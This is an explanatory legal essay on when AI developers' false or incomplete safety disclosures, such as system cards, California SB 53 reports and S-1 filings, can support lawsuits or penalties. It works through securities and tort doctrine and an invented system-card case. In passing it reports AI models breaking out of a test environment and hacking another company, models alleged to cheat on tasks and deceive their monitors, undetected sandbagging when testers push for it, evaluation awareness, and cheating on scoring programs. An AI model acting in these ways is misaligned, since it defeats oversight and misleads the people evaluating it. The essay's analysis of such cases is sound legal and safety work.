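# What an AI developer must have known for a false or incomplete safety disclosure to be actionable

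## What AI developers disclose and what makes a disclosure actionable

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about what the models can do, how staff tested them and what dangers remain. A customer or official who reads that a model is safe usually cannot rerun the tests, see the transcripts or ask the testers whether they agree with the summary. A document that is false, or true but incomplete, may be actionable, meaning it can support a lawsuit, a regulator's penalty or a prosecution. Whether it is actionable depends heavily on what the developer knew at the time, since some laws require proof that the speaker meant to deceive, while others apply even to innocent mistakes.

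Most of these rules come from fraud, securities, product and consumer law and were not written with AI in mind. Since 2025, a few US states have added statutes on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawsuits applying these rules to AI developers are recent, and complaints in pending suits contain one side's allegations, which a court may not accept.

### The documents and their readers

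The best-known disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Business customers read it before they build on the model, and safety researchers and journalists read it to look for problems. In California, a system card can also serve as a legally required transparency report if it contains the required information. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's frontier-AI law SB 53, requires a developer to publish this report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

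According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the statute applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it treats a developer as large if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The statute defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident qualify, including those in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

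The same section of the code requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier framework, which sets out its rules for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer would judge that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that would follow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in an undated account of its own framework that its capability thresholds correspond to levels of required security and deployment measures. Regulators and outside critics need the framework to interpret the card, because a test result means little unless they know what result the company promised to act on. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the California law as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk practices and disclose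 the evidence, and public bodies get the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

Incident reports reach fewer readers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate agency. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, says the report to the Office need only include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers also send the Office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models in internal use, normally every three months.

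Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Nearly every category in the definition requires death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold that would cover such intrusions. Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of 18 November include wider incident reporting and independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the July hack publicly, but a developer that stays silent about a similar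 event may break no reporting rule.

Officials can also question developers directly. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served the company with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, in September. He sued it on 16 November, and his office said that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Investigators see the answers to such questions first, and the public may see them only if the matter reaches court.

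Investors receive a different disclosure, the S-1, a prospectus that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted a warning that the company's models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic also told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as closely as he usually reads model cards and concluded that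 it played down the danger "quite a lot". Comparing an S-1 with a company's other safety disclosures matters in litigation, because differences in how the company describes the same risk to different audiences are evidence against it.

Customers rely more on advertising, help pages and public assurances than on formal filings. In a civil suit, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that the product was safe.

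### The parts of a claim

To win a claim over any of these documents, the claimant must prove each element that the relevant law requires. There must be a false or misleading statement, or a failure to disclose something the speaker had a duty to disclose. A half-truth, which is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out, can be enough. A pure omission, meaning silence that doesn't make anything the speaker has said misleading, is usually not actionable unless some rule required disclosure. The statement must also be material, meaning important enough that it would probably affect a reasonable reader's judgment. The claimant may also have to prove the speaker's state of mind and, in many private suits, reliance on the statement, harm from it, or both. The remedy may be damages, a penalty, an order to change conduct or, in a criminal case, prison.

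California's suit against OpenAI is one example, though its claims are all allegations. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit challenges OpenAI's public assurance that it ran its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight. Attorney General Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and alleges that it developed models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pleads the harm as a public nuisance, a danger to the community at large rather than a loss to any one buyer. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory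 has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since the hack.

Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards. But a company could know that its safeguards were weak and still believe what it told the public about them. A law may require proof that the company knew about the weakness or proof that it knew its statement was misleading.

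### What each claimant must prove

A private plaintiff, a regulator and a prosecutor can all bring cases over the same statement, but they have to prove different things. In securities law, for example, an investor who sues under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, must prove scienter, the guilty state of mind that fraud requires. The investor must also show reliance on the statement, which courts sometimes presume, and an economic loss that the misstatement caused. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC must also prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but not under sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933. At least one federal appeals court has ruled that the SEC need not prove reliance when it seeks an injunction under Rule 10b-5. The SEC can therefore win a case over a careless misstatement in a share offering when an investor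 suing under Rule 10b-5 would lose.

A prosecutor must prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant ordinarily needs to show only that a fact is more likely than not. Criminal fraud also requires an intent to defraud. Yet a conviction does not automatically win the civil case, because the elements differ. According to the Justice Department's brief in *SEC v. Zandford*, an appeals court ruled that a conviction for wire fraud had not established every element of the SEC's civil claim. The Supreme Court later reversed that court's judgment, but wire fraud and securities fraud still have different elements.

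State law varies just as much, even among the laws that a single official enforces. A table of penalties from the California Attorney General lists "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", for which the state can obtain an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation. The same table lists false claims for payment from the state, which carry triple damages if the defendant made them "knowingly". SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Its wording does not require that anyone relied on the statement or suffered harm. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty can reach $1 million per violation, but it applies only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

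An injured user must therefore rely on other claims. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private plaintiff pleads strict product liability, negligence and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Lawyers combine claims this way because evidence that fails to show what a company knew may still show that it took too little care, and a strict liability claim can survive even if the evidence shows neither.

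### Degrees of knowledge

The degrees run from deliberate deceit down to no fault at all.

| Degree | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Intent | The speaker aims to make the reader believe something false. |
| Actual knowledge | The speaker is aware that the statement is false or misleading. |
| Wilful blindness | The speaker strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. |
| Recklessness | The speaker goes ahead despite a serious risk of misleading that the speaker knew of or, on some tests, that was too obvious to miss. |
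| Negligence | The speaker fails to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken. |
| Constructive knowledge | The law attributes knowledge of a fact to someone who should have had it. |
| Strict liability | The speaker is liable without proof of any state of mind or lack of care. |

Scienter covers intent, knowledge and, in most courts, recklessness. Constructive knowledge is harder to rank alongside these mental states because the law attributes it to a person regardless of what that person actually knew.

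### The worked case

The following case is invented, and no real developer published the card in it. A company releases a model with a system card in which it reports that testing found "no meaningful uplift" in dangerous biology and that the risk is low. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's success at a task over what other sources allow, so a reader would take the sentence to mean that someone trying to make a biological weapon gains little from the model. Senior staff sign the card. It omits four facts:

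1. One of the five test runs crossed the company's own threshold. The signatories had this result in an annex that they did not open.
2. The testers had weaker tools than customers get. The signatories knew this.
3. In 18% of the transcripts the model voiced a suspicion that it was in a test. The signatories never saw this figure.
4. An employee objected in writing. The signatories never saw the objection.

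Each omission has an innocent explanation. A single run out of five may be a fluke of scoring. Testing often has to start before the customer version is ready. A model's remark that it is being tested does not prove that it behaved differently as a result. Employees often disagree about risk.

Each of these facts also has a worse explanation. The threshold exists to catch such a run. Weaker tools mean weaker elicitation (the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's full ability in a test), so the result may understate what a customer could get the model to do. If the model underperformed when a task looked like a test, the scores also understate its ability. Depending on what the employee objected to, the written objection may show that somebody in the company saw the problem.

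The signatories knew one of the four facts outright, though perhaps not that leaving it out would mislead anyone. They could have learned a second by opening a file, and their reason for not opening it may determine whether a court finds them careless, reckless or wilfully blind. Others in the company knew the remaining two, but the signatories did not. The case raises the questions of how much knowledge is enough to make the card actionable, and whether the four gaps count together if a court would excuse each one alone.

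## What system cards report and what they leave out

### How a developer makes a card

A developer chooses the tests for its system card, runs most of them and writes most of the text, though outsiders contribute parts. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks in which malicious instructions are placed in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

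Outside testers work on the developer's terms. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) ran five tasks during ten business days of access. It drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR also warned that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) concludes that the model remains far from replacing the company's researchers and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". A hurried reader could take this to mean that outside testers had checked the model against the threshold, which METR at least had not done.

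The version tested often differs from the one that customers use. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) without the classifiers and other safeguards that it runs in production. Anthropic also tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without its production safeguards, and measured its skill at covert influence campaigns on a variant with reduced safety training. These choices make sense for learning what a model could do for somebody who gets past the safeguards, but the scores don't describe the product that customers use. A single Anthropic *System Card* (2026) covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards, so readers have to check which one a score applies to.

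It is harder to tell who approved the text. OpenAI's Astra card opens with a seven-point summary that uses "we" throughout and names nobody. A claimant who needs to know which employee approved a sentence would have to find out from the company's internal records.

Developers can also redact what outsiders write about them. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

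Developers also revise cards after publication. By 29 September, OpenAI had logged six changes to its 3 September Astra card, including new scores on a health test it had misconfigured. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 within days. One edit lowered a score by a tenth of a point. Another added the word "frontier" to a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. This narrowed the commitment as printed, though Anthropic said it was restoring the original wording. The dates of such edits could matter a good deal in a lawsuit, because they show what a reader saw on a given day and suggest when the developer learned of a mistake.

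### Two cards from September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI organize their cards differently, but each reports some results that do the company no favours.

| | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones | Places the model at its Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get there |
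| Alignment | Rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low | Rates the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Weakness admitted | In agentic security tests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested | Human and automated monitors can learn less from its written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's |
| Where the reader must look next | The August 2026 risk report, for the basis of the alignment rating | Results for GPT-5.6 Sol, since many claims are comparisons with it |

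In simulated office work without extra instructions, OpenAI found that Astra produced a harmful or unauthorized outcome in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the test equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. It also notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from those published at launch, so a reader can't safely compare figures across cards.

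Anthropic's summary gives more verdicts on the model by itself, and those verdicts depend on judgments made elsewhere. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to this in an earlier card. Anthropic had written no new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that the model did not advance beyond its predecessor Mythos Preview. The critic did not think Opus 4.8 was unsafe, but argued that in places the card's reassurance "outruns the evidence". The card's alignment verdict of "very low" risk depended on behavioural tests that may not measure what they are meant to, on a model that may have known it was being tested, and on AI judges that closely resembled the model.

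### What the studies of completeness measured

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the December 2025 edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports about their own flagship models. The Stanford team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, as it explains in *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

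A secondary account, FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), puts the index at 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier, and attributes the drop to growing secrecy about training data, code and model design. Secrecy may explain part of the drop, but the Stanford team also changed the indicators, made several stricter and scored four companies for the first time, so the two scores are not fully comparable. A company could also lose many points for secrecy about its training data while reporting its safety tests in full.

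*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ethical guidelines for AI with the contents of model cards, the shorter documents from which system cards developed. Almost all the recommended cards discussed bias and limits on performance, but they lacked comprehensive risk assessments. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked whether 14 widely used image and video generators had public cards, and whether those cards reported any test concerning children, explicit content or child sexual abuse material. Of the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported none of the three kinds of test.

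All of these counts can reward thorough documentation of a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) acknowledges this about its own completeness score, which shows whether a developer documented a test, and warns that developers may present a high score as proof of quality. In the worked case, the company could score well for reporting that it ran five dangerous-biology tests and which tools it used, and still mislead readers about the run that crossed the threshold.

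### Documented gaps

Some developers publish no system card. The audit of image and video generators found none for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. The audit cautions that missing documentation does not mean missing safeguards, and an outsider cannot tell whether these developers lack safeguards or have only left them undocumented.

A developer may also release a version that the outside testers never checked. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But the Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the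 broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and a reader who knew that a government body had tested the safeguards might have assumed that it had confirmed the fix.

Elicitation is difficult to check from outside because it includes training as well as prompts and tools. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first reported that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic had actually trained it on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test questions. It corrected the card in November 2025, the month it published it, and said that the reported scores came from a separate set of questions on which it had not trained the model. The scores may therefore have been sound, even though the description of the training was false. A developer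 that didn't mention such training at all would leave readers just as poorly informed without making a false statement.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort measures of its behaviour as well as its ability. OpenAI looks for this awareness in Astra by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) for remarks about being graded or monitored. This method would miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down, and on 9 September OpenAI revised the card to make that limit more prominent. The card's opening summary now mentions "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness" right after the claim that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page dated 3 September, links to the full card and says elsewhere that Astra can underperform undetected when testers push it to do so. But it makes the same claim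 about alignment without the warning beside it, so someone who read only that page would not have seen the pertinent caveat there.

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns a risk report, which Anthropic uses to support its system cards. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes its admission that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

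By those numbers, the public sentence matched the company's central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

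The disagreement continued a few weeks after the August report, when Anthropic stated in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found in its November assessment that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of that acceleration, though probably not all of it, to AI. Both statements can be true, but a reader of the card would need to notice that Anthropic was counting only acceleration that was due to AI and that lasted.

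Developers can also describe a test but withhold the result. In his review of *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google did this repeatedly in its Gemini 3 Pro card and that Anthropic did it several times in a 150-page card.

### Numbers that depend on their conditions

An accurate score can still mislead readers who do not know how the tester obtained it. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The scores differed because the Foundation ran the same model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each puzzle to the model, manages what it remembers and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that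 had memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

Both numbers are correct. The 62.7% is the one to use when comparing Astra with a rival's model, because both models would have had the same help, and the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the best available tools. A developer advertising a model is tempted to quote only the higher figure, but one reporting a test for dangerous capabilities is tempted to quote only the lower, because a low score is reassuring. A plain harness helps to produce a low score, as do the testers' weaker tools in the worked case.

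METR's time horizon depends on how the evaluator counts runs in which the model cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose that a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator throws out the runs with cheating, the rate is four out of six, or 67%. These tasks are therefore longer than the model's time horizon if cheating counts as failure, but shorter under either of the other rules.

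In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a developer printed only one of the three figures without the scoring rule, the result would be real but would give the reader almost no idea of the model's ability, even though printing all three would take just one more sentence.

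### Why developers leave things out

Some details are dangerous to publish. A full transcript of a biological weapons test might teach a reader steps toward making a weapon, and anyone can copy and use a working jailbreak. This danger justifies withholding test questions, model answers and methods of attack, but it seldom justifies withholding the result. It also can't explain why a company would hide which version it tested or publish no system card.

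Anthropic gave overlapping commercial and safety reasons for its redactions to METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that the details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Trade secrecy can justify silence about training methods, and perhaps about the tools behind a strong test result. It is a weaker excuse for the August wording, because competitors would have learned little more from "close to 2, and possibly above it" than from "not yet by a factor of 2".

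Lack of time explains late cards and tests on unfinished models. It may also explain mistakes such as OpenAI's misconfigured health test, which took 19 days to correct. A developer that changes its safeguards just before launch may have no time for outsiders to repeat their work, but it knows that they have not repeated it and could say so in one line. In the worked case, haste does not explain why the signatories did not disclose a difference in tools that they knew about.

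Researchers have also not settled on methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites two proposals from 2025 alone for how to report evaluations: STREAM, for chemical and biological tests, and Audit Cards, for the circumstances in which evaluators work. OpenAI reworked its definitions of test awareness six days after publishing them and removed a chart it thought confusing. METR said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence on acceleration. A developer can therefore reasonably be unsure what it means that a model voiced suspicion in 18% of transcripts. But that uncertainty is at least as good a reason to publish the figure with a caveat as to omit it, and it does not justify choosing the scoring rule that produces the most reassuring number.

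## False statements, half-truths, silence and materiality

Whether omitting a fact from a system card is actionable depends first on what the card does say. The basic rules come from the common law, which judges develop case by case. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of that law, is not itself binding, but American courts often follow it.

### What a speaker must say

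A false statement is the simplest case. If a system card reports five test runs and the testers carried out only three, the card is false whatever else it contains. A half-truth is harder to spot because every word of it can be true. Under section 529 of the Restatement, a statement that is true as far as it goes is still a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows or believes that leaving out a further fact makes it materially misleading. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), a seller had advertised a converted house as a source of rental income without mentioning that the zoning rules forbade apartments there. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that half-truths "may be as actionable as whole lies", and the buyer won even though he could have looked up the zoning rules. That should help readers of system cards, who usually have no way to check what a card leaves out.

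Under section 551, someone who stays silent about a fact in a business transaction is liable as if he had denied it, but only if he had a duty to disclose it. The duty can arise from a relationship of trust or from a partial account that misleads without the rest. It also arises when he learns something that makes his earlier statement untrue, and sometimes when he knows that the other side is about to make a deal under a mistake about a basic fact. Otherwise he may generally stay silent. Azmat (2025), in *Doing Things With Half-Truths*, calls it the first rule of disclosure in contract and tort that "there is no freestanding duty to disclose". A business that pays for access to a model could invoke section 551 because it has a transaction with the developer, but a journalist who only reads the card could not.

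The SEC's Rule 10b-5(b) makes a similar distinction for people who buy or sell securities. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact and the omission of a material fact needed to keep "the statements made" from misleading readers.

### *Macquarie* and lists of required contents

For years the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether an investor could sue under this rule over silence alone. The Supreme Court unanimously settled the question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulfur in ships' fuel, effective in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil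 was declining, and its shares fell by about 41%.

Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Macquarie had to disclose the cap. An SEC rule called Item 303 requires companies to include in their periodic reports "known trends or uncertainties" that are likely to affect income. Moab and the US government argued that investors know about this requirement, so they take silence to mean that there is nothing to report. The Supreme Court disagreed because Rule 10b-5(b) requires a claimant to point to a statement that the missing fact makes misleading, and Moab's theory would have removed that requirement. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

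An investor therefore has no claim under Rule 10b-5(b) when a company leaves out required information, unless the omission makes something the company said misleading. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act, however, lets investors sue if a registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1, leaves out a material fact "required to be stated therein", even if nothing else in the filing misleads them. The SEC can also enforce Item 303 directly when investors can't.

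The table shows which kinds of disclosure failure can support a claim, if the claimant proves everything else.

| | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11(a) | Restatement of Torts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half-truth | Yes | Yes | Yes, under section 529 |
| Pure omission | No | Yes, if the law required the fact in the filing | Only if section 551 creates a duty to disclose |

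California's SB 53 resembles section 11(a) in this respect. Large developers must summarize the results of their risk assessments, so a report with no results violates the statute even if every sentence is accurate. But a summary need not include every result, so developers will have room to argue that they could omit any particular one.

In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court did not decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, or whether the other two parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions. Langevoort (2025) traces the requirement of a prior duty to disclose, which the Court applied in *Macquarie*, to *Chiarella*, an insider-trading case. Traders on an open market are anonymous and truly silent, and he regrets that the Court later extended the requirement to corporate disclosure in a footnote. Azmat objects that securities law identifies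 half-truths mechanically, which fits poorly with how language works. This could matter for system cards, because a lawyer might compare each sentence of a card with the missing fact and find no conflict, even though a customer who read the whole card came away with a false picture.

### Risks that have already happened

Companies often warn that something bad "could" happen, which may be a half-truth if it already has. In its annual report for 2016, filed in February 2017, Facebook warned that third parties might improperly obtain its users' data and that this could harm its business. Investors allege that a consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica, had already improperly obtained users' data and that Facebook knew. According to their complaint, Facebook employees flagged the firm in September 2015, and that December an executive told the firm it had violated Facebook's data policies. When the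 full story broke in March 2018, Facebook's shares lost nearly 18% of their value in about a week.

In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), two of the three judges held that investors had adequately alleged a misleading statement. Facebook had no general duty to announce the breach, but it had presented the risk of one as "purely hypothetical" when one had already happened. The statement could be misleading even though Facebook did not yet know how badly its reputation would suffer. The judges followed an earlier decision about Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had told investors that its risks had not materially changed after its staff discovered a privacy bug that had threatened users' data for three years.

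Judge Bumatay dissented on this point, arguing that a warning about future breaches does not imply that the company has had none. He has a point, since most investors know that large companies often suffer breaches. The majority replied that a reasonable investor would have understood the risk to be "merely conjectural". It also limited its ruling to the risk that had come true, and upheld the dismissal of claims over other warnings, such as one that the public might stop finding Facebook's products trustworthy.

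The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, and the Justice Department supported the investors on the risk warnings, but the justices dismissed the case after argument without deciding it. In February 2026, the Northern District of California let the claim about the warnings proceed as far as it concerns Cambridge Analytica's initial misuse of the data (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2026). Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. Judge Davila answered that informing the market was "the very purpose" of such filings. The investors still have to prove their allegations.

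A developer could easily make the same mistake in a system card. Suppose the card warns that a model might recognize tests, when the developer's own transcripts already show the model saying it suspects a test 18% of the time. The card would present as a possibility something the developer had already measured. Anthropic avoided this mistake when it warned in its S-1 about models circumventing safety techniques, because it disclosed that this had already happened.

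### Mistakes and statements that events overtake

A company's duties may continue after it publishes a statement. *The Duties to Correct and Update* (Mendelsohn and Brush, 2015) distinguishes two such duties that litigants often confuse. A company may have a duty to correct a statement if it discovers that the statement was false when made. It may have a duty to update a statement that was true when made but has become false because of later events.

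Courts are more receptive to the duty to correct, though they are usually reluctant to hold a company liable for breaching it. Mendelsohn and Brush describe a case that has a lot in common with AI testing. The stock exchange NASDAQ had made claims about the speed and reliability of the trading platform it would use for Facebook's first public sale of shares. According to the plaintiffs, NASDAQ then found design flaws and limits in its tests but did not correct its claims. The court refused to dismiss the case because NASDAQ had described existing, verifiable capabilities rather than making vaguely optimistic statements, which would have carried less legal risk.

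In another case, HealthCare Compare publicly agreed with analysts' forecasts of its earnings, and an internal memorandum later cast doubt on them. The court thought the memorandum was too tentative to require a correction. A developer that notices one strange transcript after publishing its card could rely on that decision. If the developer repeats the test and gets the same result, its position is closer to NASDAQ's.

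Correcting a statement quickly also helps. A court rejected a claim against Yahoo because the company had corrected its statements "in a reasonable time period". By this standard, neither Anthropic's correction to the Claude Opus 4.5 card nor OpenAI's to the Astra health scores seems slow, although a customer could do a lot with a model in the 19 days OpenAI took.

The duty to update is more doubtful. Abbott Laboratories received a warning from the Food and Drug Administration after filing its annual report on 9 March 1999. According to LexPlug's *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories*, Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit held that keeping quiet about the warning was not securities fraud, because the report was accurate when filed and the law does not require continuous disclosure. Other appeals courts accept the duty in principle. They look for an old statement that is still "alive", meaning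 that reasonable investors still rely on it, and for a fundamental change in the company. In *Updating the Duty to Update*, Pyun points out that no securities statute expressly creates the duty, and proposes that it should arise only if the old statement and the new fact are both material. Section 551 of the Restatement is firmer about parties to a deal. A seller who learns before the sale that something he told the buyer is no longer true must tell the buyer.

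These distinctions are awkward to apply to AI models. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually stay the same after the developer releases that version. If somebody later finds a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability, the model almost certainly had that ability at release. The statement "this model cannot help with X" was therefore false from the start, and the developer may have to correct it. But "our tests found no meaningful uplift" is still a true account of the tests, so a claimant would have to argue that the developer should update it. If the developer gives the model new tools six months later, a new event has made even the statement about what the model can do out of date.

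Customers can consult a model's card for as long as they can use the model, whereas a new quarterly report replaces the old one after three months, so it is easier to argue that the card's statements are continuing representations. But that argument comes from investor cases, and a court might not extend it to customers.

### When a fact is important enough

Even a misleading omission supports a claim only if the omitted fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which concerned a document sent to shareholders before a vote, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that required only that a shareholder *might* consider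 the fact important.

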